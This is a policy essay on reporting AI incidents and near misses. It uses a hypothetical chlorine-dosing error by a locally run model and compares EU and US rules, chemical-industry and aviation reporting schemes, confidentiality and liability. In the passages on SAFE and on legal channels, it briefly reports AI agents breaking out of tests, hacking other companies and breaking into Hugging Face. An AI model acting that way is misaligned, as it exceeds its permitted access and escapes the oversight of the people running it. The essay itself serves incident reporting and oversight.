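| AI Act, Articles 26(5), 72 and 73 | Deployer, then provider | Provider and national authority | At the utility, unless it judges the system a risk; no duty carries it to the developer |
| AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office | It never starts, because the model is too small and nobody was hurt |
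| Critical-entities directive | Organisations the state has identified as critical | National authority | At the authority, if the utility is on the list and sees a potential disruption |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component | Whoever makes or maintains the component | At the contractor, unless an attacker could exploit the error |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a very large model | Office of Emergency Services | It never starts |
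| REACH Article 34, if models were chemicals | Every company in the supply chain | The next company up | It reaches the developer if every company passes it on |
| Section 8(e), if models were chemicals | Makers, processors and distributors | Regulator | At the utility, unless the contractor hears of it |

### People with no duty to report

Private users have no duty to report under any of these rules. Under the AI Act, someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, and under REACH, a consumer is not a downstream user. The exclusion is sensible, since enforcing such a duty could mean inspectors questioning families about their chatbots. But if a model on a parent's phone gives the wrong dose for a child's medicine, the law leaves the parent to decide whether to report it.

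Businesses whose uses fall outside the high-risk categories have no duty to report under the AI Act's chain either. A landscaper might ask a model on a laptop how much weedkiller to mix and get an answer ten times too strong. It would be the same error as the utility's and would endanger the person spraying, but garden maintenance is not on the Act's high-risk list. If someone were badly hurt, workplace-safety law might require an injury report, but the form might well not mention the model.

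Some models no longer have a developer who will receive reports. A start-up may release weights and go bankrupt, or a student may upload a fine-tuned version and never log in again, while people go on using the files. The draft guidance's 24-hour rule moves the provider's duties to the deployer, but only for high-risk systems. For other uses, the report has no recipient. A REACH-style duty would not help if the next company up the supply chain no longer existed.

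### Should small deployers and hosting sites have duties?

One argument for extending a reporting duty to small deployers is that when a local model fails, the deployer's staff are often the only people who see it. The AI Act already requires deployers to inform the provider in high-risk uses, with no exemption for small firms. If that duty were extended to other commercial uses, on the pattern of REACH, a landscaper would only have to send a short message to whoever supplied the software.

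Such a duty could work even if hardly anyone obeyed it, because unmodified copies of a model share their flaws. This matters because the duty would be as hard to enforce as one to report near misses, and could bind millions of small businesses. In the earlier example, 2,000 utilities had 1,000 near misses a year from the same model. If each near miss had one chance in 1,000 of reaching the developer, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At one in 100, the developer could expect ten reports a year, which would be much harder to dismiss as operator mistakes than a single report if they were similar. The argument is weaker for a version that a contractor fine-tuned for a single customer, since nobody else can report its flaws.

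Other objections are more serious. Small businesses often do not know which model their software contains, and a legal duty to report would not change that. Some would report every strange answer to be safe, while others would hide their use of AI. A rule that applied only to people who run models themselves might also push them towards hosted services, although many chose local deployment to protect patients' or customers' data. Limiting the duty to errors that could injure someone and that recur when the user repeats the question would avoid much of the useless reporting, but it would miss errors that appear once in 200 runs.

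Hosting sites do not see how anyone uses a model, but they can help route reports because they have an account for each uploader and often a record of which model a modified version came from. They could put a reporting form on every model's page, forward reports to the uploader and to the developer of the original model, and keep reports about abandoned models where others can find them. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to let people notify them of illegal content, so the mechanism is familiar. But a model that gives bad advice about chlorine is not illegal content, so lawmakers would have to add a separate requirement to cover reports about it.

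The strongest argument against a duty to receive reports is that it can become a duty to judge them. A site that hosts a very large number of models could not test every complaint, and some complaints would come from competitors or pranksters. If the site were liable for every report it failed to verify, it might delete models at the first complaint or stop hosting small developers' work. Users could then move to mirror sites and file-sharing networks, which don't keep accounts or answer letters.

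A duty to relay reports, but not to verify them, avoids most of this and would bind a handful of large sites rather than millions of users, so it seems the better place to start. A narrow duty for commercial deployers to tell the supplier about repeatable, dangerous errors is also reasonable, but fining those who fail to notice one probably is not. The contractor has the weakest excuse for not reporting. It knows which model it downloaded, can test whether the original has the same fault, and was paid to make the system work. Yet no current rule requires it to tell the developer that the model sometimes recommends ten times too much chlorine.

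## Confidentiality and anonymity

The contractor might be more willing to tell the developer about the dosing error if nobody else could learn whose system had failed, and the operator might be more willing to tell the contractor if the managers who chose the model never found out. Both would probably call this confidentiality, but the word covers several arrangements that protect different people.

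An *anonymous report* is one whose author even the receiving body cannot identify. This protects the author best, since the receiving body has no name to leak or hand over. But it also cannot ask follow-up questions, such as what the operator typed, and it may struggle to tell a true account from an invented one. Nor can it tell whether ten reports came from ten operators or from one. Giving the author a case number and a mailbox for replies can help, provided the author checks it.

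In a *confidential report*, the receiving body knows who the author is and keeps the author's identity secret from everyone else. It can ask the author questions and check, for example, that the author works at a water utility. But the author has to trust the receiving body, and so does the public, which cannot see what the body did with the report.

*De-identification* means removing names, dates, places and other revealing details from a report before passing it on. It can protect a company or a patient as well as the report's author. Readers learn what went wrong but not who was responsible, and if nobody keeps the original, they have no one to ask follow-up questions.

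*Legal privilege* is a right to refuse to hand certain communications to a court or an opponent. In the United States it mainly covers a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, so the operator could still have to testify about what appeared on the screen. Privilege also discourages sharing, because a company that shows a privileged document to outsiders usually loses the privilege. If the utility's lawyers commissioned the investigation of a poisoning, they might well advise against sending the findings to the developer.

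*Public disclosure* lets anyone read a report. If the report includes names, journalists and neighbours can check the account and press the company to act, but the company may regret reporting the incident.

Wei and Heim classify reporting systems as open, confidential or anonymous according to who has access to the reporter's identity. Privilege and publication concern the report's contents rather than the reporter's identity, so one scheme can combine several of these arrangements, as most of the chemical industry's databases do.

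### Four chemical databases

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), the industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lets companies read other members' reports in its Process Safety Incident Database (PSID) only if they contribute their own. Vaughan and Kelly's *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)* lists 24 early members, including Exxon, Dow and DuPont, each of which had to report between one and ten incidents a year, depending on its sales. The form did not ask for the month, day or city. According to Sepeda's *Lessons Learned from Process Incident Databases*, a database manager sends any questions back to the company before releasing its report to the other members. Under the original design, CCPS then destroyed every record that identified the company.

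Destroying the records that identify a company protects it better than promising confidentiality, because a court could override the promise but could not obtain destroyed records. According to AIChE's *Project Scope*, for example, CCPS will keep members' data confidential except where the law requires disclosure.

AIChE's *Participant's Agreement for Participating in CCPS Process Safety Incident Database* states that without strict confidentiality the project "could not attract Participants and could not exist". Nobody seems to have tested this claim. Sepeda thinks that some companies have good reason to avoid being named, while others may be following an outdated habit.

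PSID's protections limit what it collects and who can see it. Members need not submit incidents that might end up in court, so the database probably misses some of the worst ones. AIChE's *Participation in PSID* requires each company's own administrator to approve a report before it enters the database, so an employee cannot use PSID to report something the employer would rather hide. Government bodies cannot join, and members may not discuss the contents with outsiders without written approval.

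DECHEMA, a German chemical engineering society, also hides its sources but lets anyone read the results. *History Does Not Have to Repeat Itself* (Mitropetros and Gasche, 2016) describes the process. Any chemical company in the world can email its internal report on an incident, in German or English and in any format. A technical officer removes the sender's name, the company, the location and the year, and keeps the sender's identity where nobody else can see it. A working party of specialists then reconstructs the incident, sometimes over several years, and the officer sends its questions to the sender. If the sender will not supply missing information, the working party rejects the report. After the working party accepts or rejects a report, the officer permanently erases the sender's identity.

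The report is confidential while people still have questions about it and anonymous afterwards. This avoids much of the usual disadvantage of anonymity, but a reader who notices a gap ten years later will have nobody to ask about it.

The EU's eMARS database, which dates from 1984, records the major accidents that member states must report under Seveso III, along with some from other countries. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, ran it until 2025 and left out company names and locations, reasoning that a culture of blame would greatly reduce sharing. The EEA, the EU's environment agency, has since taken over the data. Leaving out the names protects companies only from the public, because a site's operator must already have reported the accident to its national authority.

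The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) names the companies. Since July 2022 it has posted the name and location of each facility that reports an accident, with the date and the type of harm. The CSB (2025) then began publishing summaries with probable causes, starting on 14 January with 26 accidents in 15 states that had killed five people and seriously injured 17. (US law keeps the Board's findings out of damages suits, which may make publication less painful for companies.)

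Names let readers see patterns they would miss in the other three databases. In early 2023, the paper and timber company Georgia-Pacific had releases at three sites within about five weeks, and Pemex's refinery in Deer Park, Texas, had two fires in under three weeks. Without names, these would look like five unrelated events. Names also help outsiders find accidents missing from the list by comparing it with the news, as Coyle did.

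| Database | Who contributes | Who can read it | Size | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSID | Member companies, as a condition of access | Employees of member companies | Over 710 or over 830 incidents, by different counts | Members can leave out cases that may go to court; outsiders learn nothing |
| DECHEMA | Any chemical company, voluntarily | Anyone | Over 140 reports after 20 years | Slow, and often omits the names of substances |
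| eMARS | EU member states, by law, and some other countries | Anyone | An average of 33 major accidents a year in 2014–2018 and under 22 in 2019–2022 | Uneven quality, shallow analysis of causes, few near misses |
| CSB | Owners and operators of US sites, by law | Anyone | 586 reports by December 2025 | No near misses, some missing reports, summaries up to five years late |

PSID's lower count comes from AIChE, and the higher one comes from Powder & Bulk Solids' *7 Chemical Process Safety Resources You Need to Bookmark Now*. The eMARS averages come from Wood's presentation on the database and EU Reporter's coverage of a Commission review of Seveso III. Mitropetros and Gasche cite earlier research for the weaknesses of eMARS.

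The number of reports in each database depends heavily on what it accepts. The Board receives about 100 reports a year and DECHEMA publishes about seven, but this difference doesn't show that naming companies does no harm. American companies must report to the Board, while DECHEMA's working party rejects any report that contains no new lessons. Exxon's internal database held nearly 10,000 incidents when Vaughan and Kelly wrote, more than ten times as many as PSID holds now, but it also covered employees' injuries unrelated to chemical processes.

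A better test would be a scheme that changed what it disclosed but kept its other rules. The Board came close to this in July 2022, when it started posting names. According to PCI's figures, more accidents were reported in 2025 than in 2021. Companies were still learning about the rule during those years, so the rise does not show that publicity encouraged them to report. But publicity doesn't seem to have deterred many of them from reporting either. These were serious accidents, which companies must report and would find hard to hide. A company that can legally keep a near miss to itself may respond to publicity very differently.

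### The aviation model

People who design AI reporting schemes usually look to aviation, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) does in slides for a US government workshop. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot and former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina describes using the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Accascina had entered restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, making an order to stay out sound like permission to enter. Pilots send such reports to NASA instead of to the regulator or their employer. Each report has a strip that identifies the pilot. NASA's analysts can phone with questions before they return the strip, and they keep no copy, so the reports start out confidential and end up anonymous. According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, the regulator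 waives fines for inadvertent violations that pilots report within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents or repeat offenders. NASA publishes the de-identified reports and a safety bulletin based on them.

In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed a scheme of this kind for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Five members of the Open Secure AI Alliance (NVIDIA, Cisco, Red Hat, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face) wrote the draft with help from other members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, hosts the alliance. SAFE is still a proposal, as the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a request for comments.

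Developers, deployers, cloud companies, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could join SAFE, and governments could observe but have no control, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days of an incident. They would publish a preliminary account "when appropriate" within 30 days, and an update on repairs would follow within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive describes the 30-day account as subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. A company that wanted to delay publication could probably cite one of these.

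Pilots report to the aviation scheme as individuals, whereas SAFE's members would mostly be organisations, which could decide what their staff may send. NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports, while SAFE would belong to its participants, although the draft calls for independent governance. SAFE also offers no legal protection to those who report. The alliance expects companies to take part anyway because they already share information about cyberattacks, and an NVIDIA executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had recently broken out of tests and hacked other companies, are not members.

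Accascina thinks SAFE should keep reports confidential and publish their lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company whose system failed could correct errors, but should not alone decide whether publication is safe. Publication matters especially for open-weight models, because many people who run them will never join an alliance and would otherwise keep making mistakes that its members already understand.

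A reader, Justin Flores, replied to Accascina that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report, whereas an AI scheme would depend on what companies volunteer. This fits the evidence that pilots reported more near-accidents once on-board computers began recording them. Confidentiality may work best when people expect someone to find out even if they don't report, and the utility does not expect that.

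The utility could join SAFE as an operator of critical infrastructure, but its report of a misplaced decimal point would probably be out of scope. The events that members must report include unauthorised access to other systems and breaches of confidential information. The draft also covers "certain near misses", but it is about security.

### Where an AI report can go today

Existing channels give reporters little privacy. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve of them and found that nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three accepted anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they consulted did not know these channels existed and were unsure what would happen to a report after they sent it. The table combines some of their findings with the terms of the main AI laws and SAFE.

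| Channel | Who receives the report | Who else may see it | Anonymous reports | The chlorine error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | The developer | Other organisations and the public, under the developer's terms | Anthropic only | Only if it is a vulnerability in the developer's own system |
| CERT Coordination Center | A security team at Carnegie Mellon University | Affected companies and the public | Yes | Only if it is a vulnerability |
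| CISA | The US government's cybersecurity agency | Other organisations, but not the public | No | Not a security incident |
| AI Incident Database | The database's editors | Anyone | Yes | Accepted as near harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A national authority | The European Commission; officials must protect trade secrets | No, since the provider reports | Not reportable |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | Other officials; the public gets anonymised totals from 2027 | No, for developers | Not reportable |
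| SAFE, if adopted | The exchange | Affected organisations, and the public in some cases | Not settled | Probably out of scope |

Three of the twelve channels accept anonymous reports. Anthropic's covers only its own systems, CERT's covers only vulnerabilities, and the AI Incident Database publishes the reports it accepts. An operator who wanted to report a wrong dose from another company's model anonymously, without making the report public, would have had no channel to use.

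FLARE-AI, the common form that Longpre and colleagues built, fills part of this gap. It accepts anonymous reports about any model and can send one report to several organisations. It also lets whoever writes a report download it without the system storing it or sending it anywhere. The contractor could fill in the form, show it to the utility and agree what to remove before anyone else saw it.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route reports to everyone affected. The paper's main concern is that researchers often report a flaw to one developer when several have it, or to none. Like DECHEMA's technical officer, such a centre could also learn who sent a report, put the developer's questions to the sender and pass back only the answers.

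The legal channels protect companies' secrets fairly well but give the public little information. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU law did not require an independent investigation. The public learned about this and similar incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. The US government may soon add its own channel. Its Super Intelligence Force ordered work on incident reporting at its first meeting, in October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

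### What a private site would have to reveal

Many organisations run models on their own machines to keep their data in-house. A hospital's prompts contain patients' histories, and a manufacturer's may contain unpatented recipes. The utility's log probably contains little about its customers, but it shows how the plant treats its water and perhaps when one operator is on duty alone. SAFE's members would have to preserve prompts, records of what an agent did, and even credentials. They could preserve these files without sending them to anyone, but a hospital's lawyers may not want them kept at all.

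Removing names does not help much if few organisations use a model in the same way. Suppose that 2,000 utilities run the model and one sends a report without its name. Eleven yes-or-no details, each of which rules out half of the remaining utilities, would be enough to identify it, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. A careful account of one night at a treatment plant could easily contain eleven, such as whether the water comes from a river and whether the plant serves more than 50,000 people. If the contractor had made its fine-tuned version for only one customer, mentioning that version would be enough to identify the utility.

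The operator is even easier to identify. A manager who knew the date and shift would only have to check the rota. PSID's form, which did not ask for the day or month, would prevent this. Omitting them would lose little useful information, since the date seldom helps to explain an error in a file that does not change, and the file's exact version matters much more.

The model version is the one detail that an anonymized report must keep. DECHEMA often replaces the name of a substance with its hazard, and an engineer can still learn from an account of "a toxic liquid". But an account of "a language model" would be useless to anyone trying to repair or replace the model. Naming the model, however, embarrasses its developer more than the utility that deployed it. In the chemical databases, the company that had the accident is usually the one that wants to stay unnamed. When a downloaded model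 fails, both the deployer and the developer may want anonymity, and developers who ran a reporting scheme would have a motive to withhold the name that other deployers most need.

Anonymous reports can also be false. A rival could invent a dangerous answer, or a contractor could blame the original model for a fault in its own fine-tuning. Flaws are easier to check than events, because the developer can test its own copy of the model. If the chlorine error occurs once in every 200 runs, about 600 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A computer could do that overnight. If all 600 answers are correct, the report may be false, or the error may depend on records that the operator had pasted in, and the developer cannot ask an anonymous reporter which is the case. A claim that a town received an overdose is harder to check, since no test of the model can confirm it.

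Anonymity therefore does much less harm to a report of a flaw than to a report of an event, so the utility could split its report in two. The contractor could publish a flaw report that does not name the utility. The utility could give its account of the night, including why the operator noticed and whether the pump would have accepted the dose, to a body that knows its identity but has no power over it. An association of water utilities might do this well. It could ask questions for as long as it needed to and then erase the name, as DECHEMA does. If a customer sued before the association erased the name, a court might still order the association to reveal it.

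## Liability and penalties for those who report

Keeping a reporter's name secret helps only until a court asks for it, so the utility's lawyers would also want to know what could happen if the name came out. The report could lead to an inspection, a lawsuit or a critical newspaper story. The utility would face no consequences for staying silent unless the law required a report and someone discovered that it hadn't sent one.

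Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, reduced this choice to a rule. A company that cares only about money reports an event if

cost of reporting ≤ chance of being caught × penalty for silence.

If the penalty for staying silent is €1,000,000 and the chance of being caught is 1%, the expected penalty is €10,000. The company reports if doing so costs €10,000 or less, and otherwise stays silent.

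Kaplow and Shavell showed that the fine for people who report themselves should equal the right-hand side of the rule. Potential offenders then face the same expected fine as before, so the law deters just as well, and the authority saves the expense of inspecting people who have already confessed. In the example, the fine for those who report would have to be 99% lower than the fine for those who don't. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts are often modest even when offenders have a good chance of escaping punishment.

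A fine is only part of what reporting costs. Suppose a utility expects a report to cost it €25,000, with €20,000 from legal and regulatory trouble and €5,000 from staff time and embarrassment. If staying silent carries a 1% chance of a €1 million penalty, the expected cost of silence is only €10,000, so the utility would stay silent even if the regulator didn't fine it for a reported incident. The regulator could raise the penalty for silence to €2.5 million, but a small utility might be unable to pay that. The regulator could instead raise the chance of being caught to 2.5%, which for 2,000 utilities would mean inspecting 50 a year and finding every unreported event at each of them. It could pay a reward of €15,000 for reporting, but utilities might then invent near misses or take less care to avoid them. Or it could reduce the cost of reporting to below €10,000 by protecting those who report.

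Actual penalties can be far below €1 million, like the $45,273 that Pacific Gas and Electric agreed to pay over its unreported gas leak. A company with a 1% chance of being caught and fined that amount would save money by reporting only if the report cost less than $453, which would buy perhaps an hour of a lawyer's time.

A utility is much more likely to be caught after a poisoning than after a near miss, which leaves evidence only in the utility's own log. Large fines can therefore work reasonably well for serious harm, even when a model runs locally, but they do little for near misses.

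The usual saving from confessions also disappears. If checking a utility's logs costs €5,000 and the authority checks 1% of utilities, each report saves the authority €50 on average, probably less than it costs to read the report. The report is still worth having because it could protect customers of the other 1,999 utilities. Kaplow and Shavell mention such a benefit only in a footnote, about toxic spills that are easier to contain when someone reports them early. Where one report can protect so many others, there is a case for setting the penalty for those who report lower than their rule implies.

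### Two runaway reactions in France

Companies don't always calculate like this. Etienne studied a French chemical plant with about 350 employees, owned by an American group. The stirrer in a reaction vessel stopped twice, once because of a power cut and once because of a software fault, and the reaction ran out of control. A tank caught the overflow, a scrubber filtered part of the toxic gas, and only a little escaped. If other safeguards had failed too, the plant could have released a large quantity.

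French law required the plant to report both events to its inspectors. The managers knew this, and the director had once corrected Etienne on the details of a different legal duty. The managers repaired the equipment, recorded the events internally and informed the parent company, but did not tell the inspectors.

One of the safety manager's two explanations was that reporting such events to outsiders was not part of the company's culture. The group's standards required only internal reports. Etienne found that the plant generally obeyed state rules on matters the group's standards also covered, but negotiated or broke other rules, such as some pollution limits.

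The other explanation was that the inspector had shut down production at a sister plant after it reported an event. That shutdown cannot have caused the first plant's silence, because the first plant had already failed to report its own two events by then. The fear of a shutdown may still have been real. In Etienne's survey, a respondent from another plant wrote that they would "never again" report an incident, and named the cost of a suspension as their main concern in dealing with regulators. But suspensions were rare. French authorities imposed 96 in 2007, when the country had about 51,000 licensed sites, although the risk was presumably higher for a site that had just reported a runaway reaction.

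Reputation probably mattered too. The plant had gone 15 years without a formal notice or penalty, and it competed for orders with the group's other plants. Some employees also saw the two events as proof that the safeguards worked, much as people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments treated near misses as successes.

Etienne concluded that fear of being punished for not reporting "appeared negligible". The plant had made little effort to hide the events, which were in a register that inspectors could read, and managers had invited outside researchers to help fix the problem. When an operator later told the inspector about a third, almost identical event, the safety manager talked the plant out of a penalty, helped by good relations with the inspector. Penalties were small in any case. A court fined the oil company Total €2,000 for failing to report a spill at its La Mède refinery. A fine of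 that size would not persuade a company to report if it feared losing a day's production, even if it were certain to be caught.

One plant is weak evidence about an industry. The researchers arrived months after the events, nobody outside the company saw the decision being made, and Etienne could not tell how much each motive contributed. A wider survey supports the same conclusion, but its response rate was low. In 2008 Etienne asked the safety representatives of all 240 French chemical plants in the highest hazard class what they would do after an incident, and 32% replied. Of those who answered this question, 7.9% (about six people) would report at once, 5.3% (about four) would not report, and 86.8% (about 66) would assess the incident internally before deciding. A careful company may assess an incident first to find out what happened, but doing so also gives it time to decide that the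 event was not reportable.

Etienne also looked at the 135 chemical-industry events in France's national accident database for 2006. At least 108 (80%) had very likely been visible to outsiders, through signs such as smoke, dead fish or a visit from the fire brigade. Plants may report mainly what others would notice anyway, or visible events may be the more serious ones. Nobody knows how many invisible events there were.

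Dutch operators did not cite fear as a reason for not reporting their own mistakes internally, but managers who report to a regulator have more to lose. Etienne recommends that companies write external reporting into their own standards, as the Norwegian oil company Statoil did, and this may be the most practical lesson for the water utility. A rule in its operating manual that the shift supervisor must inform the contractor of any badly wrong dose would cost almost nothing, and might achieve more than a fine that nobody expects to pay.

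### Three American attempts to make reporting safer

American law has tried reducing the penalty for late reports, rewarding companies that find their own violations, and keeping investigators' conclusions out of court.

The first attempt concerned section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which requires chemical companies to tell the EPA about substantial risks. By 1990 the agency suspected that companies were withholding reportable studies, and companies complained that heavy fines discouraged them from searching their files. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) made a one-time offer to companies that searched their files and submitted what they found. Each company would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects on humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million, at a time when the law allowed fines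 of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. EPA (1991) later extended the deadline to 28 February 1992.

This lowered the penalties but did not grant immunity. Companies had to accept that each late study was a violation, give up their right to a hearing, and let the agency count these violations against them if they broke the same rule again. The ordinary penalties still applied to any study they should have submitted but left out. Because the total penalty was capped, a company that had submitted about 167 studies without human data paid nothing for any more, so it had no financial reason to hold back doubtful cases.

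EPA received about 10,500 submissions through the programme, more than half of the 20,070 it received under section 8(e) between January 1977 and November 2015. According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, 123 companies had settled by 1996. If those companies made all the submissions, they filed an average of about 85 each.

The amnesty does not show that lower penalties alone produce reports, because the agency also warned that it would pursue companies that stayed out. The toxicity studies were also easier to find than evidence of a corrected chlorine dose would be. A toxicity study is a long document that several people have worked on, and it may stay in a filing cabinet for decades, whereas the utility could delete its server log next month just to free up disk space. An amnesty also works best once, because companies that expect another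 have a reason to wait for it.

The second attempt, a policy EPA adopted in 1995, was broader and permanent. EPA would reduce civil penalties, and not recommend criminal prosecution, for companies that audited themselves, disclosed their violations and corrected them. Etienne's review of research on the policy found that most disclosed violations were minor, and that companies seemed to use disclosure to build trust and keep inspectors away. The French plant had similarly told inspectors freely about small problems, which helped it look transparent while it kept quiet about the runaway reactions.

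The policy did not apply to the more serious events, and most violations may have been minor to begin with, so its results don't show that self-reporting brings in only trivia. A legally minor report can also matter a great deal to engineers. The chlorine near miss broke no obvious rule and hurt nobody, so a company trying to look cooperative might be quite willing to disclose it. An AI scheme that attracted thousands of such reports would be a success.

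The third attempt limits how courts can use an investigation. The statute in CSB's *Legislative Authority* bars anyone from using the Board's conclusions, findings or recommendations about an accident in a lawsuit for damages arising from it. Federal rules apply the bar to the Board's reports, including its statement of the probable cause (eCFR). They also extend it to expert opinions from the Board's staff (FindLaw, 2025), since a lawyer could otherwise get the same conclusions by calling an investigator as a witness. The Board's structure and powers came from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes, according to the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*.

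The bar covers the Board's conclusions but not the facts, so injured workers can still use instrument records, call witnesses and hire their own experts. After the Texas City refinery explosion, BP set aside more than $1 billion for claims. The bar probably makes companies less afraid of an investigation, but the size of the effect is hard to measure because the Board has never operated without it. It also offers little to a company deciding whether to make the first report, because it does not protect the company's own account.

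### Is it safer for a developer not to know?

Like the utility, a developer has reason to fear receiving a report, because once it learns about a danger, it may have to act.

Under American negligence law, a company can be liable if it failed to take reasonable care against a danger it knew or should have known about. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, also describes a duty to warn customers after a sale. The duty depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people who need a warning, and can reach them effectively, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. Courts have not settled how far this applies to AI models. A developer of downloaded weights could argue that it does not know who its users are, though it can post a warning on the download page. It can no longer argue that it did not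 know of a danger once it has received a report of it, such as an email about chlorine doses.

An invented example shows when a developer saves money by not receiving reports. Suppose the dosing model causes two serious events a year across all the utilities, with damages of €5 million each. Without reports, victims prove in 20% of cases that the developer should have known of the flaw, so it expects to pay €2 million a year. If the developer has reports on file, victims succeed in 90% of cases, so it expects to pay €9 million a year if it reads the reports and does nothing.

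If the developer releases a corrected model, the amount it expects to pay depends on how many utilities install the new version. If half of them do, it expects to pay €4.5 million, which is more than if it had never looked for problems. Looking reduces the expected payment only if the correction reaches more than about 78% of the copies. A developer whose users downloaded the model may therefore not gain by looking. One that hosts its own model nearly always does, because it can correct every copy at once.

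Suppose instead that the developer has to pay for harm caused by the flaw whether or not it knew about it. It then expects to pay €10 million if it does nothing and €5 million if half the utilities install the correction. Each corrected copy reduces the amount it expects to pay, so it has a financial reason to find out about the flaw and correct it.

Even under negligence law, a developer that avoids learning about incidents risks being held liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs at the time had none either, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer with no channel for receiving reports, because a web form costs much less than a radio did, relative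 to the harm it might prevent. The paper also cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, who thought that thorough records of how a company manages its risks could reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. These are the professionals' expectations, and courts may treat AI cases differently.

Regulators can also refuse to accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse for not reporting. Under EPA's guidance on section 8(e), companies do not have to search for information about risks, but their duty to report covers what a prudent person in their position would be expected to know. Deliberately avoiding information does not release them from that duty. An AI law could likewise treat a developer that closed its inbox for incident reports as if it had read the messages.

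### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes much closer to making companies pay whether or not they knew. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Copies in use before that date stay under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software, so a dosing system installed in 2025 might fall outside both.

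If the operator had entered 20 and a customer had been hurt, the customer could probably have claimed against the contractor as the system's manufacturer. The contractor could not have avoided liability by arguing that a human typed the number, because a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The customer might also have had a claim against the utility for supplying defective water.

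Whether the model's developer would also be liable depends on how it released the weights. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt. A company would not be exempt if it charges for the model, or supplies it in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than improving security or compatibility. Courts will have to decide whether giving away weights to attract customers to paid services counts as commercial. Some popular licences also restrict what people may do with the weights, so models released under them may not qualify as free and open-source.

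When a contractor builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the contractor is liable for the model's defects and the model's developer is not. This puts the financial pressure on the contractor, the company best placed to use a report, because it would pay for the next poisoning. The contractor also has a reason to tell the developer about the flaw, since a better model would lower its own risk. An exempt developer would have less to gain, and the old worry about knowing too much would remain for it under national negligence law. (The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with claims based on fault, but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.)

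Licence disclaimers do little to limit liability to injured people. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 supply the software "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. Under the directive, however, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and a customer who drank the water never agreed to the licence. The disclaimer matters more between companies, because it might prevent a contractor that had compensated a victim from recovering the money from the developer.

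The directive's most useful feature for reporting is that a company cannot defend itself by saying it did not look for defects. A manufacturer can sometimes escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, but its own failure to discover it is not enough. Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A developer or contractor that collected reports of wrong doses and ignored them would probably have to disclose them.

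The directive does not apply to the near miss, because nobody suffered any damage. It also compensates only people, not organisations, so the utility could not use it to recover the cost of flushing its pipes. It affects near misses indirectly, by giving a contractor that expects to pay for a later, harmful error a reason to want to hear about earlier ones.

### Which reports should the law protect?

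A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects those who report an incident from some or all of its legal consequences. Aviation's reporting scheme for pilots has one, but the SAFE proposal for AI does not.

The proposals for AI differ in whom they protect. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models. This would help people who study hosted chatbots, but protection from suspension would not help someone who has downloaded a model and needs no account to use it. At the other extreme, the RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Congress in June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if the developers published certain technical documents. Kierans and colleagues suggest a middle course based on American nuclear law, which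 caps what the industry must pay after an accident. They think a cap could persuade AI companies to accept strict documentation standards, though they acknowledge that it would not limit the harm itself.

A safe harbour for those who report can also protect the careless. Suppose the contractor never tested how its system handled decimal points. Ten utilities tell it about wrong doses, and it forwards their reports to the developer but changes nothing. Then a wrong dose poisons a town. If forwarding the reports were enough to give the contractor immunity, the victims would be left to bear their own losses. Broad immunity would also weaken the main reason to fix the system.

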